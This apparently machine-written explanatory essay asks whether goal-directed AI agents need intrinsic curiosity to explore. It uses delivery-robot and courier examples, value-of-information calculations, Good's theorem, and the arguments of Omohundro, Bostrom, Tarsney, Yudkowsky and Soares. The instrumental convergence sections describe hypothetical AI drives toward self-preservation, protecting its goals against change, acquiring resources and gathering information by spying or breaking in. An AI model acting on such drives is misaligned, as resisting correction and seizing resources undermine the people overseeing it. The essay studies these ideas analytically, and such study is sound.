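# When the World Makes Exploration Useful to an Agent That Is Not Curious

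## Exploration, curiosity and instrumental goals

An agent that does not value knowledge for its own sake may still need to gather it to achieve a goal. Suppose a hospital gives a new delivery robot a box of blood samples to take from the lobby to the pathology laboratory, but no floor plan. The robot cannot deliver the samples until it knows where the laboratory is and which doors stay locked, and it can only find out by going down corridors, reading signs and trying handles. It explores only to make the delivery, so if someone gave it an accurate map, it would stop exploring and go straight to the laboratory.

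The hospital robot can illustrate most of the terms used in this subject. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Saying that the robot "wants" the samples delivered means only that it picks actions because they lead to delivery, not that it has feelings. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. For example, the robot might follow a sign to pathology if it sees one, and otherwise try the nearest corridor it has not yet visited. Engineers often produce such a rule by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, the outcome receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The robot's makers might set the reward at 1 for a delivered box and 0 for anything else. Knowing the reward used in training is not enough to establish what the trained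 agent pursues.

*Exploration* is choosing actions for the information they yield about the environment, and *exploitation* is choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. On its first morning, the robot explores when it turns into an unmarked corridor to see what is there. By the second week it knows a route, and taking that route is exploitation, even if a shorter one lies behind a door it never tried. Both definitions depend on the reason for an action, so the same movement can be either. If the robot turns left because the laboratory is probably on the left, it is exploiting, even though it will also learn what is there.

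An agent's *final goal* is what it pursues for its own sake, which for this robot is delivering boxes. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal, such as a charged battery or knowledge of the second floor. The robot engages in *instrumental exploration* when it looks around only because what it finds will help with deliveries. *Intrinsic curiosity* means valuing new information or experience for its own sake. A robot with intrinsic curiosity would still have a reason to look into the linen cupboards after learning the way to every room on its rounds.

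How much the robot needs to explore to make its deliveries depends on the hospital. It needs to explore very little in a building with one corridor and a sign over each door, but a great deal in one where half the signs are out of date and a good map will serve for five years of deliveries. *World structure* means these features of an environment: what there is to learn, what the agent must give up to learn it, and how far the knowledge helps later. *Instrumental pressure* is the reason a situation gives a goal-directed agent to act in some way, whatever the agent values for its own sake. Decision theorists measure the instrumental reason to look by the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after an observation rather than before it.

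### What "curiosity" can mean in an AI system

Researchers apply the word to a training method, to a trait of the trained system and to a pattern of behaviour, and it is easy to slide from one to another. (Soares (2023), in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, objects to a related slide, between curiosity as a pleasure, as an evolved drive and as a set of useful behaviours.)

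The training method exists because a system that earns reward only for success may never stumble on success. Engineers therefore sometimes add an *exploration bonus*, extra reward for novel, surprising or informative experience. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of reinforcement learning for language models, describes such bonuses as auxiliary rewards that push the model towards kinds of attempt it has seldom made. For a worked case there is *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), in which the researchers trained a language model to answer questions by retrieving passages of text. One version of the model learned from this sum:

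total reward = task reward + 0.1 × novelty reward

The task reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the correct one. The novelty reward was 1 if no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. The formula therefore gives a small bonus for unusual searches, and whether training leaves the model with a preference for them is an empirical question. The bonus did not help much in this experiment. The version trained on the task reward alone expanded its abilities more, though the comparison is a little unfair because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. The researchers suggest that the bonus had little to add because the model already produced 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem before any of this training.

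*Trained curiosity* is the degree of intrinsic curiosity that an agent has after training, when any exploration bonuses have stopped. Training with a bonus might produce a good deal of it, or it might produce an agent that explores well but does not value exploration for its own sake. Training without a bonus might also produce some, as evolution seems to have done in humans. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, observes that humans have a separate curiosity drive, although in principle they could have valued information only as a means to reproductive fitness. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the same possibility for machines in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence to investigate things because it calculates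 that doing so is useful, without any delight in discovery, but they allow that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final goals, as humans did.

Attempts to measure curiosity in language models start with behaviour, which an observer can see. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) includes a test of what it calls inherent curiosity. The model receives a statement, such as that football matches in Brazil usually come with unusual social rituals, and annotators record whether its reply contains at least one information-seeking question. A reply that asks about popular traditions counts, but one in which the model says it is intrigued and then describes the singing and dancing does not, because it requests no information. This is a sensible way to sort replies, but "inherent" is a strong word for what the test detects, since a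 model might ask a question because training favoured replies that keep a conversation going. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), which studies the questions that models put to people, claims only to measure curiosity as expressed in conversation. The researchers warn that the language model they used as a judge may confuse curiosity with uncertainty, elaboration or the mere continuation of a task.

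Better sorting rules would not remove the difficulty. Two robots might start work in the hospital on the same morning, one that wants only to make deliveries and another that also values seeing new rooms. Both would start by touring the second floor, because both need to know it. An observer with a perfect record of their movements could not tell which robot was which, since the need to find the laboratory is enough to explain either tour. A lack of exploration would not settle the question either, because the robot that values new rooms may keep to its route all day if its battery is low or its training penalised detours. The writer Gwern Branwen, in a comment under Soares's essay, describes an agent that has learned the best possible way to explore a family of environments. He writes that it may look curious to a naive observer although it "places zero intrinsic value on information", and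 that it would decline to investigate in places where the observer expected it to.

A better test is to make further information useless and see which robot keeps exploring. If both have an accurate map, the one that values new rooms should still make detours. But the other might wander as well, because it may doubt the map, expect the hospital to move its wards next month, or have a habit of exploring, learned in training, that no longer serves any goal. An observer has to know something about what the agent believes and how far ahead it plans before counting a detour as evidence of curiosity.

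### Instrumental convergence

A cleaning robot or a security robot would have had a similar reason to tour the building. This is a small example of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early and influential statement of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

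Omohundro's argument assumes a rational agent, which has a utility function that scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and which takes the action with the highest expected score. His stock example is a chess robot whose utility depends on the number of games it wins. More computing power would help the robot choose better moves and win more games, so actions that gain computing power score well, even though nobody wrote computing power into the utility function. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot also has a reason to stay plugged in. The same argument applies if the goal is proving theorems or making money.

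Omohundro's 2008 paper lists the drives in order, starting with a system's drives to model its own operation and to improve itself. Next come clear goals and economically rational behaviour, then protection of the utility function and of the system itself, and finally the acquisition and efficient use of resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper in March 2008, explains that self-improvement matters so much because a system that speeds up its own learning performs better for the whole of its future. The list includes self-knowledge, which the system needs before it can safely alter its own workings, but has no separate entry for knowledge of the outside world.

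Exploration appears in his other versions of the argument. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, lists four drives, towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Of these, creativity leads a system to explore new ways of raising its utility. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes an "exploration drive" directed at resources, since whoever finds them early can use them for longer and keep rivals away. The same passage includes a motive to acquire information, whether by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. The earlier lists already assume some learning, since a rational agent in the 2007 talk, by definition, revises its picture of the world after every action. A separate argument is needed only to show that an agent would go out of its way to learn, rather than just learning from whatever happens.

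Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent's goal more likely to be achieved "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He covers information under cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, and for similar reasons, he writes, agents will tend to value many kinds of information instrumentally, though some knowledge is useless to a given agent or not worth what it takes to acquire.

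Bostrom also objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower sometimes resists. Most adults have good instrumental reasons to fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. The objection matters here because "exploration drive" sounds like another name for curiosity, while in Omohundro's usage it means something closer to an instrumental reason to explore.

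His wording covers a range of goals and a range of situations, which should be treated separately. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the range of goals precise by imagining an agent with a randomly drawn utility function. An instrumental goal is convergent, roughly, if such an agent would be more likely than not to have reason to pursue it. In the hospital, the goal stays fixed and the situation varies. The same delivery robot has a pressing reason to explore a badly signed building but hardly any reason to explore a well signed one.

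Tarsney lists information and cognitive self-enhancement as separate candidates for convergence, which suits this report better than Bostrom's arrangement. Exploring changes what an agent knows about its surroundings, whereas self-improvement changes the agent itself, and one could be a convergent goal even if the other is not. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the standard argument that an AI able to improve itself would do so because greater capability helps with essentially any goal. Even if he is right, an agent could still have reason to explore, since a robot can map a hospital without changing its own design.

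### Three views and a question about prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that exploration doesn't require curiosity, because an agent that can estimate how useful a piece of information would be will seek it out whenever the search is worth the effort. Others hold that effective exploration needs a built-in drive, because an agent needs a reward for curiosity to become capable enough to plan its inquiries well. Some doubt that the question arises often, because an agent frequently has no reason to explore. For example, the facts may not bear on its goal, or someone nearby may already know them.

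A person could consistently believe both that exploration needs no curiosity and that most environments call for little exploration. The two sides disagree more sharply about whether ordinary reward is enough to make learners explore when they are not yet good at planning.

They would make different predictions. Suppose that a language model scores low on a test of curiosity, and the hospital then puts it in charge of the delivery robot. If exploration needs no curiosity, the score is little help in predicting what the model will do in a building it does not understand. The model asked nothing about Brazilian football because it had no use for the answer, but it has to find the laboratory to make its deliveries. If exploration needs a built-in drive, the low score is a reason to expect that the robot may settle for the first route that works. Someone who thinks that environments seldom reward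 exploration would want to see the building before making a prediction.

Bostrom proposed using convergent instrumental reasons to predict the behaviour of agents whose final goals are unknown. He expected this to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons they have. But he thought it could predict only that an agent would pursue an instrumental goal, not which actions it would choose. Tarsney is more cautious. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but shows that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. This kind of reasoning may be enough to predict that the delivery robot will leave the lobby and start looking for the laboratory. It is much less useful for predicting which doors the robot will try, or whether it will stop at one marked "staff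 only".

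## When information is worth its cost

A small example shows when an agent without curiosity should give up some reward to learn something. An automated courier carries parcels between two towns and aims only to earn as much as possible. The road it knows pays 6 per trip. A second road, which it has never driven, pays either 10 or 0. The courier considers these equally likely and knows that the amount will be the same on every trip.

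If there is only one trip to make, the courier should keep to the known road, because the second road pays only 5 on average. Suppose a shop sells an accurate map that shows whether the second road is good or bad. Half the time the map will show a good road, and the courier will take it and earn 10. Otherwise the courier will stay on the known road and earn 6. The courier can expect to earn 8 on average with the map and 6 without it, so it should be willing to pay up to 2 for the map, even though it has no interest in maps for their own sake.

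That 2 is the map's value of information. In symbols, the value of any signal is:

VoI = E_s [ max_a E(U | a, s) ] − max_a E(U | a)

Here s is the signal, a is an available action, U is the payoff and E is an average weighted by probability. In the first term, the agent picks the best action for each signal, and the formula averages the results. In the second term, the agent must pick a single action for all cases.

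Ronald Howard, a professor of engineering at Stanford, defined this quantity in a 1966 article, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard was dissatisfied with the standard mathematical theory of information because it measures the information in an event by its probability alone. On that measure, losing all your money on the stock market carries as much information as having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally likely. He wanted a measure that also counted the consequences. The courier wants only news that could change its route, whereas an agent with intrinsic curiosity might want whatever news would surprise it most.

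Uncertainty alone therefore does not make information valuable. If the second road paid either 5 or 0, the courier would be just as unsure about it, but the map would be worth nothing because the known road is better in both cases. The quality of the evidence also matters. Suppose the courier can't get a map but can ask a passing driver, whose tips about the second road are right 80% of the time. After a favourable tip the second road pays 8 on average, and after an unfavourable one the courier stays on the known road, so the tip is worth 1. A tip that is right 60% of the time still changes what the courier believes, but it is worth nothing because a favourable one raises the second road's average only to 6, which the known road already pays.

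In Howard's own example, a company bidding for a contract does not know what the work will cost it (anything from 0 to 1) or what its cheapest rival will bid (anything from 0 to 2), with all values equally likely. Its best bid is 5/4, which earns 27/96 on average. Learning its own cost before bidding would add 1/96, and learning the rival's bid would add 27/96. The rival's bid is worth 27 times as much to learn, though its range is only twice as wide, because a company that knows it can win the contract whenever it wants by bidding just below it. Learning both facts is worth 29/96, slightly more than the two values added together. An observer who considered only how uncertain the company was about each fact would underestimate how much more effort it should put into learning the rival's bid than its own cost.

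### Exploring over many trips

When nobody sells a map, the courier can find out about the second road only by driving it. On that first trip it expects 5 instead of 6. On every later trip it will use whichever road turned out better, and so expects 8. Over n trips, trying the second road first yields

5 + 8(n − 1)

compared with 6n for staying on the known road throughout. For one trip that is 5 against 6, so the courier should not explore. For two trips it is 13 against 12, so exploring already wins, and for ten trips it is 77 against 60. If the courier is going to explore, it should do so at once, since each trip of delay gives up an expected 2. It should never explore on its last trip, because it will have no use for what it learns.

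How soon exploring becomes worthwhile depends on how much the courier gives up to do it. If the known road paid 9 instead of 6, the courier would on average give up 4 on the trial and gain only 0.5 on each later trip. Exploring would then break even at nine trips and come out ahead from the tenth.

What the courier learns must also stay true. Suppose the second road keeps its condition between two trips with probability q, and otherwise landslides and repairs reset it, with the same even chance of 10 or 0. After a good first trip, the second road then yields 5 + 5q on average. Over two trips, exploring now beats 12 only if q is above 0.6. If the road changes more often than that, one more trip doesn't give the courier a reason to explore.

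These calculations assume that the courier remembers its trips. A courier that forgets each trip as soon as it ends faces the same choice every morning. It gets 5 on average if it explores and a guaranteed 6 if it doesn't, so exploring is never better, however many mornings there are. A notebook in the cab would give it a reason to explore, even if the roads and its goal stayed the same.

The sums also hold only if the courier cares as much about later trips as about the first. If there are two trips and the second counts for a fraction w of the first, exploring yields 5 + 8w and the known road yields 6 + 6w, so exploring is better only if w is more than 1/2. With an endless series of trips, each counting for a fixed fraction of the one before, that fraction only has to be above 1/3, because the later gains add up. Memory and horizon belong to the agent at least as much as to its surroundings,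 so an observer cannot tell from the roads alone whether a courier should explore them.

An agent has a very strong instrumental reason to look for information when acting without it almost always fails. Suppose the courier reaches a gate with 100 possible codes and may enter only one, and the delivery is worth 10. A guess is worth 0.1 on average. If a note beside the keypad gives the code, reading it is worth 9.9, and almost any agent that needed to get through the gate would read it. But that value depends heavily on the one-attempt limit. If the courier could keep trying codes, losing 0.01 per attempt, it would need 50.5 attempts on average without the note and one with it, so the note would save it only about 0.5.

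### Good's theorem

A free signal did not lower the courier's expected earnings in any of these cases. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that it never can for an agent that maximises expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer to act on probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a close forerunner of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had also sketched a version in the 1920s but never published it.

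The proof requires only basic arithmetic. For each action and each possible signal, we multiply the probability of the signal by the action's average reward given that signal. The results for the courier with an accurate map are as follows.

| | Map shows a good road | Map shows a bad road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the known road | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Take the second road | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Take the better road in each case | 5 | 3 | 8 |

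A courier that does not look has to choose one action for both columns, and the best it can do is 6. A courier that looks first can choose the larger entry in each column, which gives it 5 + 3 = 8. The larger entry in a column can't be smaller than the entry for the action that the courier would have chosen without looking. Since that is true of every column, it is true of the total. The same reasoning works for any number of actions and signals, and if f(j, k) stands for the entry for action j under signal k, the theorem says

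Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only when one action is at least as good as every other, whatever the signal is. In that case, looking at the signal neither helps nor hurts the agent.

The theorem concerns average payoffs, calculated from the agent's own probabilities, which may be mistaken. A courier that follows the tip that is right 80% of the time will end up on a bad road one time in ten and earn 0 where it would otherwise have earned 6. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's other assumptions. The observation must leave the facts and the available actions unchanged, unlike striking a match to see whether it is dry. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. The theorem can fail if any of these conditions is not met, and it does not apply to a trial run on the second road,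 which costs the courier an expected 1.

### From free information to a convergent goal

Good's theorem shows that an agent with a given goal need not avoid free information. The instrumental convergence thesis makes a broader claim, about agents whose goals nobody knows. Tarsney connects the two by considering what an agent can bring about, whatever it wants. Each strategy open to an agent produces a *lottery*, a probability distribution over final outcomes. In the simplest sense Tarsney defines, an agent has more power when it can choose from more lotteries.

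The courier's trip can end with a payment of 10, 6 or 0. Without a map, the courier can take the known road and get 6 for certain, take the other road for an even chance of 10 or 0, or toss a coin to choose between them. If someone gives it a free map, it still has these options, because it can put the map away unread. It can also follow the map, for an even chance of 10 or 6, or do the opposite of what the map suggests, for an even chance of 6 or 0. Tarsney argues more generally that an agent with free information can still do whatever it could have done without it, by acting the same way regardless of what it learns. So free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, and often enlarges it.

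His Proposition 1 covers a choice between two positions, one of which offers every lottery the other does, plus some extra ones. An agent with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. It can't do worse there, because its favourite lottery from the other position is still available, and for some utility functions one of the extra lotteries is better.

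We can gauge how strong this tendency is by letting the courier rank the three endings in any order, instead of by money. If it likes the 6 ending best, it will take the known road with or without a map, and if it likes that ending least, it will take the second road either way. The map helps only an agent that ranks the 6 ending between the other two, which is one agent in three if every ranking is equally likely and there are no ties. Tarsney assumes that indifferent agents choose at random, so half of the others will also take the map, bringing the total to two thirds. That satisfies his definition of a convergent instrumental goal, but only a third of these agents would pay anything for the map.

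Proposition 2 has a stronger condition and a stronger conclusion. The larger set must surround the smaller one, so that the agent could start from any lottery in the smaller set, move a little probability from any outcome to any other, and still be within the larger set. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then choose the larger set. The courier's map does not meet this condition, because an agent that likes the 6 ending best can already get it for certain and has nothing to gain.

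Three unmarked doors would meet this condition. If they lead to three different outcomes in an order the agent doesn't know, each door gives it a one-third chance of each outcome. A directory would let the agent choose the outcome it prefers, so any agent with a preference among the three will want the directory and accept some small risk to get it. The gate with 100 codes is somewhat similar. Information comes closest to being useful for every goal when an uninformed agent has almost no control over what happens.

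The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that by definition an ability that costs nothing can't be a disadvantage, so a thesis about such abilities is true but dull. Tarsney replies that his results also show when agents will incur costs or run risks to strengthen their position, and that the results support more specific claims about survival and information. This reply seems fair for cases like the three doors, where even an agent with unknown preferences would accept some cost, but it is less persuasive for the courier's map, where the proposition doesn't settle whether a given agent would give up anything.

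Tarsney says that information is almost never free and that real options are rarely related in the way his propositions require. If the map costs 1, an agent that buys it can no longer finish the trip with the full 6. Each position now offers something the other lacks, so neither proposition applies. To predict whether the agent will buy the map, an observer has to return to the value-of-information formula, which requires knowing what the agent wants.

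### The cost of working it out

The formula also leaves out the effort of applying it. The courier has only two roads to compare, but a robot in a large building would have to consider everything it might see and what it would do afterwards. Arnob and Stein (2024), in *Active Information Gathering for Long-Horizon Navigation Under Uncertainty by Learning the Value of Information*, treat this calculation as intractable in general and train a neural network to estimate the answer instead. Their simulated robot has to reach a distant point in an office building that it has only partly mapped. In one layout, a room near the start, slightly out of the robot's way, contains a map of the whole building.

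With the planner that used the network's estimates, the robot travelled an average of 228 units in this layout. It averaged 254 with a similar planner that lacked the estimates, and 258 when it always fetched the map. The map was therefore worth fetching only on some occasions, and the robot did better by identifying them than it would have with a fixed preference for fetching maps.

A planner may also overlook information worth gathering. In a standard test problem, an agent faces two doors, one with a pot of gold behind it, worth 10, and the other with a tiger, worth −100. Opening a door at random is worth −45 on average, so the agent should listen for the tiger first. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, notes that a widely used planning algorithm, which chooses actions by simulating possible futures, handles this problem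 well. It does badly when a long time passes between gathering information and using it, because its limited simulations do not connect the information with its later benefit. Pokharel added a measure of uncertainty to the rule that decides which actions to simulate next, and the altered planner did significantly better on a test with such a delay. An agent can therefore have a strong instrumental reason to gather information and still not do it, and something like an exploration bonus may help.

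### Reading the value of information from a diagram

An outside observer will often not know the payoffs and probabilities in the formula. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how much the observer can work out from cause and effect alone. They represent a decision as a *causal influence diagram*, which has nodes for facts about the world, the agent's decision and its utility, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent knows that fact when it chooses. For a single trip, the courier's diagram has arrows to earnings from the condition of the second road and from the choice of route. Buying the map adds an arrow from the condition of the road to the choice.

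To test whether a fact could be worth knowing, the observer draws an arrow from it to the decision in the influence diagram. The observer then checks whether the agent could learn anything more from the fact about the utility its decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. If not, the fact has no value, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. Otherwise, the fact has positive value for some probabilities and payoffs. Everitt and colleagues prove both halves, so no other test based on the diagram alone could rule out more facts. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the simplest case, in which the agent earns 1 if its decision matches a fair coin toss. The agent earns 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it doesn't, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

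The observer answers the question by tracing paths through the diagram from the fact to the utility, a procedure called *d-separation*. A path along a chain of causes is closed if the agent already knows something in the middle of it. News of a landslide may be useful to a courier without a map, but a courier with an accurate map already knows what the landslide did to the road. A path through a common cause is closed if the agent already knows that cause. Mud on other vans is a clue to the state of the road, which a courier with the map already knows.

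A path through a common effect, by contrast, opens when the agent knows what is in the middle. Suppose a toll keeper tells the truth about the second road when he is in a good mood and says the opposite when he is in a bad one, and each mood is equally likely. Knowing only his mood is worth nothing to a courier, because his mood doesn't affect the road, and hearing only his report is worth nothing, because it is as likely to be false as true. A courier that knows both can work out the condition of the road, so together they are worth 2, as much as the map. This is an extreme version of what Howard found in the bidding problem.

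Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a model that predicts the grades of university applicants. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education and so the student's grades, and gender affects none of these. Knowing the school can therefore have value to the model, but knowing the student's gender can't. Knowing the student's race could have value only if the university stopped giving the model the student's high school.

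The diagram does not show how much a fact is worth. A courier whose known road pays 6 should pay up to 2 for the map, and one whose known road pays 11 should pay nothing, but the diagram is the same for both. The observer also has to know what causes what. The proof by Everitt and colleagues covers only a single decision, but Van Merwijk and colleagues extend it to several, provided that the agent remembers the relevant past observations.

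With two trips, the courier's memory is an arrow from its earnings on the first trip to its choice on the second. Remembering can have value because the road's condition affects earnings on both trips, which leaves an open path from the first earnings to the second. If the road's condition were drawn independently before each trip, there would be no such path, and the memory would be useless whatever numbers we chose. For agents that forget things they would need later, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, prove that some of the conditions in a proposed test for whether information can have value are necessary, but nobody has yet established a complete test.

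## The view that an agent can explore without being curious

The courier wants a map only for the money it will bring in. Nate Soares wrote *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* because he kept meeting economists and technologists who overlook this kind of agent. They tell him that an AI will surely be curious like us, since anything that isn't curious can't learn. He thinks they confuse three things. The first is that people enjoy finding things out and value it for its own sake. The second is a drive to investigate, which natural selection favoured because of what it made our ancestors do. The third is the useful behaviour itself: noticing a surprise, attending to it until an explanation turns up, and using the explanation to get something done.

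Soares agrees that an AI with difficult aims will probably need to explore, but he denies that it must therefore have a drive to explore or enjoy exploring. He compares the case with survival. A robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck has run it over. It can work this out and reject any route that takes it in front of a truck, without fearing death. A robot that did fear death would choose much the same routes. The two would behave differently only after somebody else had brought the coffee, because a robot that cared only about coffee would then have no further reason to keep out of the road.

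Soares argues that "the AI must do what curiosity does" does not entail "the AI will value discovery". One possible agent that explores without valuing discovery is enough to prove this, and the courier is such an agent. Soares also suspects that real AI systems will not value discovery as people do. The courier example can't establish this second claim, because its truth depends on what training produces, and Soares acknowledges that an AI might develop something vaguely like a human instinct.

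### Investigating for no obvious reason

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the case in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with an argument they reject, which is that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) without curiosity would give itself a delight in discovery. According to that argument, it would otherwise never learn about the world, and might even die because of some fact it had not bothered to discover. A mind that clever would surely notice the defect and fix it.

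Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a total lack of interest in learning would be ruinous. But they call the choice between delight and indifference a false dilemma, because an agent can also act on an estimate of what information is worth.

That answer seems to fail when nobody could have made the estimate. For example, you might notice an odd patch of ground, dig there only because you want to know what's underneath, and find buried treasure, even though you had no reason to think the patch mattered. An agent that investigates only when it has a reason to expect something useful would not have dug.

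Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human curiosity is already selective. People are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about finding their hand still attached to their wrist in the morning. Evolution shaped these reactions according to what had been worth investigating in the past. Another kind of mind could study the same history and form the general idea of information that proves valuable for reasons nobody foresaw. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating squawks and looking at odd patches of ground only when that takes little effort, and adjust the policy as results come in. The textbook formula adds up the benefits of particular answers, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a mind with this general idea can also estimate how often a certain kind of information turns out to be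 useful.

An invented example shows that such a policy can include a lot of digging for no particular reason. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each patch it digs up and gains 100 for each treasure it finds. It thinks there is a 10% chance that odd patches hide treasure one time in twenty, and a 90% chance that they never do. The next patch then has a 1 in 200 chance of hiding treasure, so digging it up brings in only 0.5 points on average, and an agent that will only ever see one patch should leave it alone. But an agent that expects to pass 1,000 patches will come out about 326 points ahead on average if it digs up the first 50, which would look like curiosity to an onlooker, and continues only if it finds treasure.

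The result depends on the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before it has looked. If it had put the chance that odd patches ever hide treasure at one in a thousand instead of one in ten, it should not dig even once. If that estimate were wrong, the agent would never discover it, though a creature that liked digging might do so by accident. So the reply to the buried-treasure example works only for an agent with reasonable expectations about the kinds of things it meets.

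People are not always curious about the most useful knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people long thought an angry Thor was a great explanation of lightning, while students today are often bored by the mathematical explanation, which is far more useful. Human curiosity is much older than science, and evolution has not had time to adjust it. They expect a superintelligence to do better by generalising from fewer examples and changing its policy as soon as new kinds of knowledge become valuable.

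They make the same argument about novelty. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to make every plausible kind once. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that forever. This is the courier's problem with a very long horizon. The agent explores on an enormous scale and then stops, whereas an agent that valued novelty for its own sake would keep exploring.

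### Whether an agent would give itself a curiosity drive

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent able to alter its own design would not decide to add curiosity, because it would judge any change of goal by the goals it has when it makes the decision. They describe an AI that wants the universe to contain as many titanium cubes as possible and that is urged to become a mind that pursues happiness. The AI can predict quite accurately that it would be happy afterwards and would not want to change back. It declines because it can also predict that it would spend some of its resources on happiness and make fewer cubes. Most people would likewise decline a pill that made them care about titanium cubes above everything else, even though they would be glad of it after taking it.

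Suppose an agent already explores whenever it expects the information to be worth the effort. Giving itself a final desire for discovery could change its behaviour only by making it explore when it expected the information not to be worth the effort, which it would see as a pure loss. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking a drug that makes you love opening car doors. You already open car doors when you need to get into the car, and the drug might leave you in the car park, opening and closing one instead of buying groceries. Similarly, a chess player doesn't need a sentimental attachment to pawns, and will probably play better by protecting them only when that helps to win.

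On this view, an agent that does care about feeling good wouldn't choose curiosity either. It would have no reason to make its good feelings depend on investigating new things when it could arrange to feel good all the time.

The argument assumes that the agent already estimates the value of information well, including information whose value is hard to foresee. Some agents do not, such as the planner that Pokharel altered, which had tended to overlook distant benefits. A robot that knew it had this weakness would have a reason, given its own goal, to push itself to explore more. Even then, it could follow a rule that it was free to drop later, such as "look into one new corridor a week", without starting to value corridors for their own sake.

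Yudkowsky and Soares go further and suggest that an AI that began with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a calculation. They argue that an agent can get more of whatever it wants by not wasting resources, and that a curiosity drive wastes some on things like useless puzzle games.

This seems right for some agents and wrong for others. An agent that values discovery for its own sake will judge a proposal to remove its curiosity by that value. It can predict that it would then discover less of the sort of thing it likes discovering, so it should refuse, for the same reason that the titanium-cube maker refuses happiness. Nor would it consider the puzzle games a waste. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a drive from the mental machinery that endorses it, and in a footnote they limit the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to do the work in an emotional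 way. Their prediction therefore applies to an agent that has an urge to investigate but would rather not have it, much as a person may want to stop checking the phone. It gives no reason to expect that intrinsic curiosity will wear away as an agent becomes more capable.

### How a learner gets there

If curiosity can last once an agent has it as a final goal, it matters whether training instills it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that it could. They concede that language models may come to value some instrumental strategies for their own sake, and they say that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They would expect those to differ from human curiosity, which they regard as one odd and inefficient way to make an agent seek information. They are surer of this than of their forecast that a superintelligence will simply calculate.

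A reader who replied to Soares gives a human example of a means that has become an end. He regards his survival instinct as a rough approximation of the fact that you can't achieve much when you are dead. The instinct evolved because it led to more offspring, yet he says that having a million children would not make him content to die. He could more easily be persuaded to die for goals he holds dear, but even then he would prefer to live.

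A harder objection comes from a reader who feels strongly that powerful AI systems will have curiosity drives by default, unless their makers go to some trouble to prevent it. He grants that a superintelligence can plan its way to the behaviour of a curious mind, but asks, "how do you get there?" He thinks a curiosity drive is a very effective supplement to the reward because it lets a system improve its abilities through free play.

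The difficulty he raises is real. To work out that 50 holes were worth digging, the agent in the treasure example needed a sensible prior, an expectation of many more patches and the ability to plan across all of them. A system at the start of training may have none of these. A newly built hospital robot whose motors move at random cannot calculate that the second floor is worth a visit, because it does not know that the building has floors. It also cannot learn from a reward for deliveries if it never makes a delivery. Telling it to estimate the value of information would not help, because that is one of the skills it would have to learn.

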